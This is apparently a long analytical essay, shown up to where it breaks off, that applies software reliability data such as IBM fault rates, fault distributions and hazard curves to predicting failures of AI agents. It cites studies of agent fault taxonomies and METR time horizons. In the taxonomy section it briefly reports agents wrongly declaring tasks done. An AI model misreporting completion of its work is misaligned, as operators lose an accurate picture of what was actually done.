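# What decades of software defect and outage data predict about failures of deployed AI agents

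## What do fault, failure and reliability mean for software and for AI agents?

Software reliability engineering measures how often programs fail and forecasts how often they will fail later. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) traces the field's statistical models to the early 1970s. Since then, engineers have collected failure logs, bug reports and outage reviews from systems as different as telephone exchanges, aircraft and web services.

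An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. It might search a customer database, edit a file or send a payment. Companies now let agents do such work with little supervision, though agents are too new for anyone to have decades of failure data on them. The software record is the obvious place to look for predictions, but a prediction carries over to agents only if words like "failure" and "rate" mean the same thing for both kinds of system, and checking that they do takes some care.

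### From fault to failure

Engineers divide what most people call a bug into faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, as far as anyone can establish it.

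Suppose a billing program mishandles 29 February. The fault is the flawed line of code, which can lie dormant for four years. On the leap day it becomes active and puts a wrong number of days into memory. That wrong value is the error. A failure occurs if the program then sends out an invoice with the wrong total. If a later routine happens to recompute the total first, no failure occurs, and many errors end this way. The billing program's failure is in turn an external fault for the accounting system that receives the invoice, where it can lead to new errors and failures.

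Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, rather than by its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. They accept that this can make failures "subjective and disputable". The problem is worse for agents, whose specification is often two sentences from a user. If a user says "clear out the old files" and the agent deletes last year's accounts, it has arguably complied.

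### Reliability and the measures around it

Reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment, so a reliability figure is meaningless without both.

Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of use at a given moment. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe a system test with 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. By the end, their model put the failure intensity at about 0.85 per hour, down from about 13 at the start. Such a fall, as testers find and fix faults, is called reliability growth. If the intensity stays constant at $\lambda$, the reliability over a period $t$ is $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$. At 0.85 failures per hour, this system has a 43% chance of running for an hour without failure and an 87% chance of running for ten minutes without one.

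The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small unit of work, given no failure so far. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail in their first ten minutes and 45 of the remaining 900 fail in the next ten, the hazard drops from 10% to 5% per ten minutes. If 90 had failed in the second period instead, the count would still have fallen, but the hazard would have stayed at 10%. In general, reliability is $R(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t z(x)\,dx\right)$, where $z$ is the hazard rate. When $z$ is constant, this reduces to the simpler formula $R(t) = \exp(-zt)$. The hazard rate describes the time to a first failure, whereas failure intensity also applies to systems that keep running after each failure.

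An operational profile lists the inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. An agent might get one in a thousand ordinary refund requests wrong, but one in twenty when two customers share a name. At a shop where 1% of requests involve a shared name, it fails on about 0.15% of requests. At a shop where 20% do, it fails on about 1.1%, roughly seven times as often, although the software is identical. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that when people speak of a product's reliability, they really mean its reliability in a particular environment. For the same reason, test results carry over to real use only if the test inputs resemble the real ones.

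Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, the denominator of a failure rate. Five wrong refunds in 2,000 is a higher failure rate than twenty in 100,000. Musa and Ackerman measured exposure in processor time because software can't fail when it isn't running. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), Pan, Hong and Xie suggest task-hours or tool calls for agents. They illustrate the need to measure exposure with 479 reports of four manufacturers' self-driving test cars dropping out of autonomous mode in California. The manufacturers rank differently by raw count than by events per mile.

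Availability is the share of time in which a system is ready for use. It equals the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. A service that runs for 99 hours and then needs an hour of repair is 99% available. A service that runs for 99 seconds and then hangs for one second is also 99% available, but it would interrupt every ten-minute job. Availability also doesn't measure whether a system's actions are correct, so an agent can be available all year and still send payments to the wrong people.

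### The parts of an agent

The model is only one part of a deployed agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness, or scaffold, is the ordinary code around the model. The scaffold supplies the prompts, keeps the memory, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Tools are the services the model can call, such as a database search or a payment system. The environment is the setting in which the agent acts, including files, websites and records.

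Permissions determine which actions the agent may take and which need a person's approval first. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, treats them as part of the harness. They should be considered separately in a discussion of faults, because a permission can be wrong even when all the code is right. Liu also argues that evaluators should test the model and its harness together, since changing only the harness can change the result of a task.

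Anna Schmidt asks for a refund of 80 euros, and a refund agent sends the money to a different Anna Schmidt. The fault may be in the model, if the search returned both customers with their email addresses and the model picked the one whose address didn't match the request. It may be in the scaffold, if the conversation grew too long for the model to take in and the scaffold lost the customer number when it cut or summarised the older part. It may be in the search tool, if the tool returns only the first match without indicating that there are others. It may be in the permissions, if the agent's login also opens a sister company's records and the Anna Schmidt it found is that company's customer. Or, if a clerk merged the two customers in the shop's database last week, the fault is in the environment and everything else worked as designed.

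The payment log could look the same in all five cases, but the repairs differ. A better model would help in the first case, possibly in the second (it might detect the missing number and request it), and hardly at all in the others. A rule that refunds go only to the card that paid would have stopped most of these payments, so its absence could also be called the fault. In an example from Pan and colleagues, nothing seems broken, yet a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it.

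In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on simulated customer-service tasks and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. Agents can also have faults outside the model. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sorted 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects by the part of the system in which they arose. The largest group, 155, arose in infrastructure such as software dependencies and error handling. Another 86 arose in reasoning and control, and more than half of those concerned the connection to the model's provider. The sample leans heavily towards toolkits for building agents, though, and includes only problems that developers reported and fixed in code, so a model's bad judgement in a live refund would probably seldom appear in it.

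### Why identical inputs can give different results

Ordinary code is deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state gives the same output, but reliability engineers still treat its failures as random. Littlewood explains that the randomness comes from the inputs. A program that failed once on some input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when such an input will next arrive. Lyu adds that nobody knows where in a large program the faults lie. Some faults are still hard to reproduce because they need a rare combination of input and internal state. Avižienis and colleagues call these faults elusive and think that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive.

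Agents add another kind of randomness. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output, but often it doesn't. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. Providers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose analysis Willison (2025) quotes, names varying batch size as the main cause. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from different text.

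Such small differences can grow over an agent's many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. At temperature zero, one agent solved 18.2% of the tasks on its worst pass and 21.4% on its best. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then developed into different approaches. The same model in another scaffold, with random sampling on, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

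Those runs used open models below the frontier, but Rabanser and colleagues found the same weakness in models released up to mid-2026, where agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. The amount of variation depends a good deal on the setting. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated clock and fixed random seeds, 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result in all three runs at temperature zero. Eight tasks, notably ones sensitive to timing, produced most of the inconsistent results.

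Variation can also be harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the arguments, or values they passed to the tools, varied more (0.69). These differences did not predict failure, and many were as minor as "Alice" versus "alice". But the account number in a refund is also an argument, and changing it would send the money to a different account.

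The two sorts of chance fit into one formula. Write $p(x)$ for the frequency of input $x$ and $q(x)$ for the chance that the system fails on it. The probability of failure per request is then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\,q(x).$$

For deterministic code, $q(x)$ is 0 or 1, and all the randomness comes from $p$. For an agent, $q(x)$ can also be anywhere in between. A deterministic program that passes a test on some input will pass it again, but an agent with $q = 0.1$ on that input has a 90% chance of passing a single test despite the problem. The average failure rate also doesn't show whether retrying will help. One agent may always fail on a tenth of its tasks, and another may fail a tenth of the time on every task. Retrying helps only the second, but, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

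### Steps, runs and services

A failure rate needs a unit, and for agents the three main choices are the step, the run and the deployed service. A step is one action within a task, such as a database search. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A deployed service is all the runs over a period of calendar time, plus any time when no run can start. Older engineered systems also use different units. Littlewood cites a nuclear protection system with a limit of one failure per thousand demands, aircraft controls with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour, and an air traffic system with an expected downtime of at most three seconds a year. Converting one of these figures into another requires knowing how often demands arrive and how long repairs take.

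The same error rate per step can produce different failure rates per run. Suppose the refund agent makes an error in 1% of its steps, and a run takes 20 steps. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the run, the probability of a clean run is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, so 18% of runs fail. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, about 2% fail. If it repairs none, but the errors are concentrated in a few confusing requests with four errors each, 5% fail.

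The failure rate per run is also not enough to work out how reliable the service is. At 1,000 runs a day, a failure rate of 2% means about 600 wrong refunds a month. There could be 20 every day, or all 600 could happen on one day when the customer database went wrong. A complete shutdown for a day would not change the rate per run, because no runs would take place. Lyu sets run-based measures aside partly because runs can differ so widely in length. One agent run may take five steps and another five hundred. To convert a failure rate from one unit to another, an analyst needs a model of how errors combine within a run and how runs depend on each other.

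### Seven predictions

Half a century of failure counts from ordinary software has produced a handful of regularities. If agents follow them, then:

1. A small share of the faults in an agent system will cause most of its failures.
2. The risk of failure will follow a simple curve as a run goes on, so that results on short tasks predict results on long ones.
3. An agent service will fail less often as its operators find and fix faults.
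4. Changes, such as a new model version or an edited prompt, will set off most outages.
5. Local faults will spread through whatever many agents share, for instance a model provider or a login service.
6. A second agent or a checker will prevent fewer failures than it would if the two failed independently.
7. Harm will be heavy-tailed, with a few incidents making up much of the total.

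## Do a few faults cause most failures?

Software engineers often describe the quality of a program by its defect density, the number of faults they have found per thousand lines of code. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, estimate that programmers make 50 to 60 errors per thousand lines and that one to ten remain in ordinary software after delivery. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, gives lower figures from developers who took unusual care. Les Hatton, who wrote C code under strict rules of his own, got down to about 0.24. The company Praxis measured 0.22 in a system that advises helicopters landing on ships, and 0.04 in a smart-card security project of 100,000 lines. At ten per thousand lines, a program of that size would contain 1,000 known faults. Praxis's contained four. (The units differ a little, since Hatton counted only executable lines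 and Praxis also counted comments, which makes a density look lower.)

Some faults cause failures thousands of times as often as others, so removing half of a program's faults may not halve its failures. For the same reason, the Praxis program's 250-fold lower fault density doesn't show that it fails 250 times less often. Mills and colleagues call such densities "irrelevant and misleading" as a guide to reliability, because users experience failures, not faults.

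Density also depends on how much people use a program. Derek Jones, who collects and reanalyses data on software engineering, writes in *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), on his blog Shape of Code, that "Program fault reports are caused by its users." A program that nobody runs has no reported faults, however bad it is. Jones also compared fault reports with installations on the blog, for 14,565 programs in one release of the Debian operating system. Reports grew roughly as the 0.3 power of installations, so a program with ten times as many installations had about twice as many reports. The scatter was huge, though, and people install many programs that they hardly use. When Jones added figures on regular use from Ubuntu, a related system, the fit got worse. Nobody has a reliable way to correct fault counts for usage.

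Jones also tested the effect of input directly. Other researchers had used coding agents to write many versions of a program that decides from radar points whether a missile is approaching. Jones changed the distribution of the test points but not the code, so each program's defect density stayed the same. Three of the programs then gave wrong answers up to 3.9 times as often, whereas a new random seed changed the number of wrong answers by only 10–20%.

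Evidence can be much more convincing when it includes how much the software was used. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) cites the software of IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, which had 63,000 lines of code and millions of users. Nobody reported a software failure in more than six years. Some typists may have encountered a failure without reporting it, but the software is very unlikely to have failed often.

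### Adams's study of IBM software

Edward Adams of IBM had the usage data that most studies of faults lack. His 1984 paper, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, covers faults that customers reported in nine mainframe products between 1975 and 1980. Jones knows of only a handful of fault datasets that include usage, and Adams's is the largest. Adams sorted the faults by the average time a single customer would have to run the product before the fault caused a failure. The long times, such as 5,000 years, are estimates from a statistical model in which each fault causes failures at random, at its own rate.

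Cobb and Mills reproduce his results in eight classes. Each class fails about three times as often as the one above it.

| Years of use per failure, for one fault | Average share of faults | Range over the nine products | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 31.2–34.3% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 27.1–28.8% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 17.8–20.4% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 8.7–12.8% | 7.9% |
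| 50 | 5.2% | 4.4–6.5% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 1.9–3.2% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.3–1.5% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 0.0–1.1% | 30.0% |

The last column is each class's share of faults divided by its years per failure, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. Faults in the top row outnumber those in the bottom row by more than 80 to one, but each fault in the bottom row causes failures about 3,000 times as often. As a result, the two classes with the most years per failure contain 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures. The two with the fewest years per failure contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures.

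Cobb and Mills call it remarkable that nine such different products have nearly the same distribution. The distributions are similar in the table's upper rows, but small differences in the bottom rows have a large effect on how often a product fails. By the table's figures, 1,000 faults would cause about 14 failures per year of use if distributed as in the eighth product, and about five if distributed as in the ninth. Two programs of equal length could therefore have the same defect density and still differ about threefold in how often they fail.

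Now suppose a program has 1,000 faults in the average proportions. A fault that fails once in $T$ years contributes $1/T$ failures per year, so the total is

$$\lambda = \frac{334}{5000} + \frac{282}{1580} + \frac{187}{500} + \frac{106}{158} + \frac{52}{50} + \frac{25}{15.8} + \frac{10}{5} + \frac{4}{1.58} \approx 8.44$$

failures per year, or one every 43 days. The developers remove 500 faults, namely all 334 in the rarest class and 166 in the next. This prevents $334/5000 + 166/1580 \approx 0.17$ failures per year. The defect density has halved, but the failure rate has fallen by only 2%, and users now see a failure every 44 days. If the developers had instead removed just the 14 faults in the last two classes, the rate would have fallen to 3.9 per year, or one failure every 93 days.

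The result in this example depends on which 500 faults they remove. Removing a random half would cut the failure rate by half on average, but the result would vary a lot because 14 faults account for more than half of the rate. In practice, which faults get removed depends on how people look for them. Cobb and Mills point out that tests designed to cover every path through a program are as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does. They therefore want testers to draw test cases in proportion to expected use. Testing this way, like ordinary use, tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first. The early fixes then prevent far more failures than the later ones, which is why failure rates can fall steeply at first and then level off.

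Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for problems they had not yet met, which IBM called preventive service. Installing a fix takes work, and the fix can introduce a new fault. A customer who will use a product for ten more years has about a 1 in 500 chance of meeting a given 5,000-year fault. If more than one such fix in 500 causes the customer a new failure, installing them does more harm than good. Adams concluded that most of the benefit comes from removing a small number of high-rate faults, which users find early in a product's life. Once the code has had hundreds of months of use, he thought, the typical customer does better to fix most problems only when they occur.

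A third of Adams's reports concerned faults that each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. In the table, these faults cause less than 1% of failures. Ladkin correctly notes that testing has little chance of finding them, but he confuses a share of faults with a share of failures when he infers that testing will miss the causes of about a third of all failures.

Rare faults can still do harm. If a fault causes one failure per 5,000 years of use, a company with 10,000 customers will see it about twice a year. The British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over money missing from accounts in its Horizon computer system. In later litigation, its lawyer argued that one Horizon bug was rare. The bug had affected 16 branches, with an average impact of £1,000. He divided 16 by some 3 million monthly branch accounts and put the chance of the bug affecting any branch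 at about 1 in 190,000. On Shape of Code, Jones objects that such a figure cannot give the chance of a failure somewhere in the system. Calculating that chance would require knowing how many faults Horizon contained and how likely each was to be triggered by an input. Jones knows of nobody outside research projects who has ever obtained this information for a program.

Adams's table also doesn't measure how much damage each failure did. In an early project that Mills and colleagues describe, programmers checked about half of the product by mathematical argument. That half contained a quarter of the errors but caused less than a tenth of the severe failures. For agents, the number of failures could be a much worse guide to the damage, since misnaming a variable and deleting the customer database each count as one failure.

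### Uneven code or uneven use?

Many engineers also believe that about 20% of a program's code contains 80% of its faults. This belief concerns where faults are located, and it could be true even if every fault caused failures equally often.

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) tested whether a few modules contain most of the faults in two releases of a telephone switching system, one with 1,669 faults in 140 modules and the other with 3,646 faults in 246 modules. About 20% of the modules contained 60% of the faults that testers found before release. The faults found after release were more concentrated, with at least 80% of them in 10% of the modules. Andersson and Runeson repeated the analysis on three projects with about 8,000 faults. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated it on five releases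 of another telephone product, with about 18,500 faults. All three studies found that faults were unevenly spread. In the first two, the modules with the most faults did not make up most of the code, so their size alone can't explain the result.

The studies disagree on whether the modules with the most faults in testing also have the most faults later. Fenton and Ohlsson found little or no support for this, but both replications found that fault-prone modules tended to stay fault-prone. However, Galinac Grbac and colleagues counted faults as "post-release" if testers found them at customers' sites before the product went into operation, so their result is weak evidence about the faults users encountered. In *A critique of software defect prediction models*, Fenton and Neil (1999) had already argued that fault prediction was weak partly because nobody knew how faults relate to failures.

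Jones thinks that uneven use explains much of the 80/20 pattern. People use some functions every day and others almost never, so they report faults in the code they run. On this view, a module with no reported faults may be one that few people use. His reanalysis, on Shape of Code, of a study of 25 Python programs is consistent with this. Tests called 2.6% of the methods (small units of code) more than 10,000 times each and 62% fewer than 100 times. Within a method, the most common path ran about four times as often as the next most common. Real use is probably more uneven, because test suites are meant to exercise the whole program.

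Jones's explanation is hard to confirm because researchers usually have the code but not data on how it is used. Walkinshaw and Minku (2018), in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*, found that basic measures such as length could not reliably identify the 20% of files with the most fixes. Fixes to those files also commonly involved other files that developers fixed much less often. Jones asked two AI systems to group the files of a few of the same projects by function, to see whether fixes clustered in certain functions (*Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents*, Shape of Code, 2026). Both found a mild correlation at best. He considers the data inadequate because they lack the files' ages, and older files have had more time to collect fixes.

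Uneven use of features can't be the full explanation either, because the pattern also appears in programs that do only one thing. The radar program that Jones tested comes from a much older experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who tracked down the individual mistakes in their programs. According to Shape of Code, one mistake caused about 80% of the wrong outputs and a second caused another 16%. The program only classified radar points, so it had no popular or neglected features. The two mistakes caused most of the wrong outputs because so many inputs triggered them.

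### What is a fault in a trained model?

A programmer can find and correct a faulty line in an agent's scaffold, which is ordinary code. But a trained model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusted together, so there is no faulty line to correct when it refunds the wrong Anna Schmidt.

A more practical approach is to describe the fault by the inputs on which it shows up. A failure region is a set of inputs on which a system goes wrong. Every fault in ordinary code has one, and users trigger the fault whenever their input falls inside it. The idea works equally well for an agent, even if it fails on only some of its attempts at such an input. With $p(x)$ for the frequency of an input and $q(x)$ for the chance of failing on it, as before, a region $F$ contributes

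$$r_F = \sum_{x \in F} p(x)\,q(x)$$

failures per request. A region can be very large and still contribute almost nothing if users hardly ever enter it. Presumably that is how most of IBM's 5,000-year faults remained so rare.

The refund agent described earlier fails 50 times as often when two customers share a name. Shared names cause about a third of the wrong refunds at the shop where they come up in 1% of requests, and 93% at the shop where they come up in 20%. An engineer at the first shop would see one sizeable problem among many, while an engineer at the second would report that one fault causes nearly all failures.

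Regions also make faults harder to count. "Customers who share a name" could be one failure region, or it could equally be three: parents and children at the same address, strangers in different cities, and people whose names differ only by an accent. With ordinary code, developers can count the fixes they made. That count is also rough (Cobb and Mills complain that software errors, unlike failures, are "imprecise"), but it has some basis in the program. With a model, an analyst can make the number of faults almost as large or small as they like by dividing the inputs differently, so whether a small share of faults causes most failures has no definite answer.

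For models, a better version of the claim would be that most failures come from a small share of requests that someone could identify in advance. Without "in advance", this would be trivially true of any agent that mostly works, because the failed requests are themselves a small share. An operator could test the claim by using one month's requests to choose the categories most likely to fail, then counting how many of the next month's failures fall in them. The result would apply to that operator's mix of requests, but perhaps not to others'.

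Failure regions in a model are also difficult to repair. A developer sees one request that went wrong and has to guess which others would go wrong in the same way. Training the model on more examples of customers who share a name might shrink that region. But retraining also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so the agent could get worse at partial refunds, for example. It may be safer to leave the model unchanged and add a rule to the scaffold that blocks a refund unless the email address on the order matches. The model would still confuse the two customers, but the rule would stop most refunds to the wrong one.

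### Where studies of agents find faults

Several groups have collected and classified faults in agents. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 4,341 bug-related posts and pieces of code and labelled 1,268 of them. Most came from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, and the rest came from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and the forums of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On Stack Overflow, 57.1% of the bugs arose in the agent core, which coordinates the agent's tools, memory and planning. The most common kinds were mistakes in program logic (22.6%), problems with software libraries (18.8%) and wrong configuration (18.1%). Only 5.9% were "model bugs", a label that mostly covers requests for something the model can't do, such as asking a chat model to draw a picture.

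The 6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of agent failures that models cause. In the same data, 60.6% of the bugs crashed the program and 1.6% made it fail without any record of the failure. Programmers tend to ask for help with crashes while building an agent, but hardly anyone would post the code on Stack Overflow after a finished agent sent a customer's refund to a stranger. The posts are also rather old for this field, since they peaked in 2023 and the collection ended in March 2025. They therefore describe models and libraries that developers have largely replaced.

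In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 397 records of failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub into 65 types. They found the GitHub records by searching for terms such as "timeout" and "wrong tool". Of the GitHub failures, 51.7% came from the agent's own behaviour, 47.5% came from outside conditions such as a broken service, and 0.8% were mixed.

The two sources give very different pictures of how agents fail:

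| Type of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external service or tool fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| The agent misreads what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |

The share of each type of failure depends heavily on who is reporting. Researchers who write papers about agents look for weaknesses in reasoning, while developers who file reports on GitHub want their software to run, so the shares can differ even if both groups describe their own experience accurately. Li and colleagues say the differences need not reflect how common each failure is in practice. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When a second person independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures, agreement on the type was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

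Three of the 65 types account for 47.7% of the GitHub records. This resembles Adams's result, but a type can include many different faults. "An external service or tool fails" covers 315 records from many projects, which probably had hundreds of separate causes. One of the other two types is a general category for outside failures that the researchers couldn't classify more precisely. Each GitHub report also counts once, whether its fault caused one failure or a million.

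The last problem affects all such collections, including the 385 repaired faults that Shah and colleagues sorted. They can be used to estimate each type's share of faults, but not its share of failures. Someone who studied IBM's products this way would have concluded that the 5,000-year faults in Adams's table were the largest problem, because they were the largest class. The agent studies could lead to the same mistake. A fault type that makes up 1% of the reports could cause half of the failures in use, or almost none.

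Studies of complete runs come closer, because the researchers know how many runs they examined. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which researchers derived from more than 1,600 recorded runs, lists 14 ways in which agents go wrong, including repeating a step, stopping too early and wrongly concluding that the task is done. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the list to 310 runs in which agents tried to diagnose faults in simulated computer operations. Failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, contained 2.6 of the 14 problems on average, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

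Sebin and colleagues also looked at successful runs, so they could check which of these problems matter. Repetition appeared in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, and it may even help, since engineers also check a reading several times to see whether a repair has worked. Losing track of the conversation was much more serious. It happened in 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, 7% of Kimi K2's and none of Gemini 3 Flash's. The conclusion is less clear for wrongly confirming that the task was done. Sebin and colleagues call this the strongest predictor of failure but later list it among the problems from which an agent can recover.

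Even this study has no equivalent of Adams's table. Its 14 problems describe behaviour, and a single fault can cause several of them. A model that loses the conversation history may then repeat steps, drift off the task and stop too early, so a count of 5.3 problems per run could come from one cause. The benchmark's designers also chose the mix of incidents, and a real operations team would meet them in other proportions.

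None of these studies measures how often each fault causes a failure in use, so the first prediction remains untested for agents. It likely holds for scaffolds, which are ordinary code. For models, companies that run agents on a large scale are best placed to test it, because they can record every request, not just those that someone complained about. They would still have to recognise the failures, including those that raise no alarm.

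They would also need far more runs than researchers have examined so far. If an agent fails in a particular way once in 1,000 runs, there is a 73% chance that the failure never occurs in a study of 310 runs. In a refund service that handles 1,000 requests a day, it would occur about once a day.

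## Does an agent's risk of failing change as a task goes on?

Companies give agents jobs that might take a person five minutes, such as processing a refund, or a week, such as moving a shop's accounts to new software. If the risk of failure followed a simple curve as a run goes on, an operator could test an agent on short jobs and calculate how often it would fail on long ones. The best data for checking whether it does come from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

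### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of the tasks that an agent completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits this curve to the results:

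$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the slope $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $S(t)$ is 80%.

The horizon measures the size of a task, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

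*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites an estimate of about 4 minutes for GPT-4's 50% horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on LessWrong. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) against taking that number literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

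The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change how fast they double. Choices in the analysis also affect the horizons. In another note, METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

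*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon measured on software tasks that a program can grade is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent could do work that needs judgement, such as running a complaints department.

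### A constant risk per minute

AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation, which is that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake for every minute the task would take a human.

Suppose a task takes a person $t$ minutes, and divide it into $n$ equal pieces. If the agent fails at rate $\lambda$ per minute, its chance of failing on one piece is about $\lambda t/n$. It has to get every piece right, so its chance of completing the task is $(1 - \lambda t/n)^n$. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches the familiar formula for a constant hazard:

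$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, and the 50% horizon plays the part of the half-life, $T_{50} = \ln 2/\lambda$. The horizon for any other success rate $q$ follows from it:

$$T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

For an 80% success rate, this gives $0.32\,T_{50}$, or about a third of the 50% horizon. For 90% it gives about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth.

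The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord compared the prediction with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which is close given how noisy the data are. The gap is larger for GPT-5, with 44 minutes predicted and 25 estimated. However, METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement and depends partly on the curve METR chose.

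The constant-risk model fit people less well than agents. The professionals in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant risk, they would have succeeded about 0.4% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought this might be because people are better than agents at correcting their earlier mistakes, or because the graph combined people of different ability.

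### Curves with a falling risk

Reliability engineers often replace the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}, \qquad z(t) = \frac{\kappa}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{\kappa - 1}$$

The scale $s$ sets how long tasks can get before success becomes unlikely. The shape $\kappa$ sets how the hazard rate $z$ changes. At $\kappa = 1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard rises when $\kappa$ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when $\kappa$ is below 1, as it does for a batch of products in which the badly made ones break early. At $\kappa = 0.6$, the hazard drops by 24% each time the elapsed length doubles.

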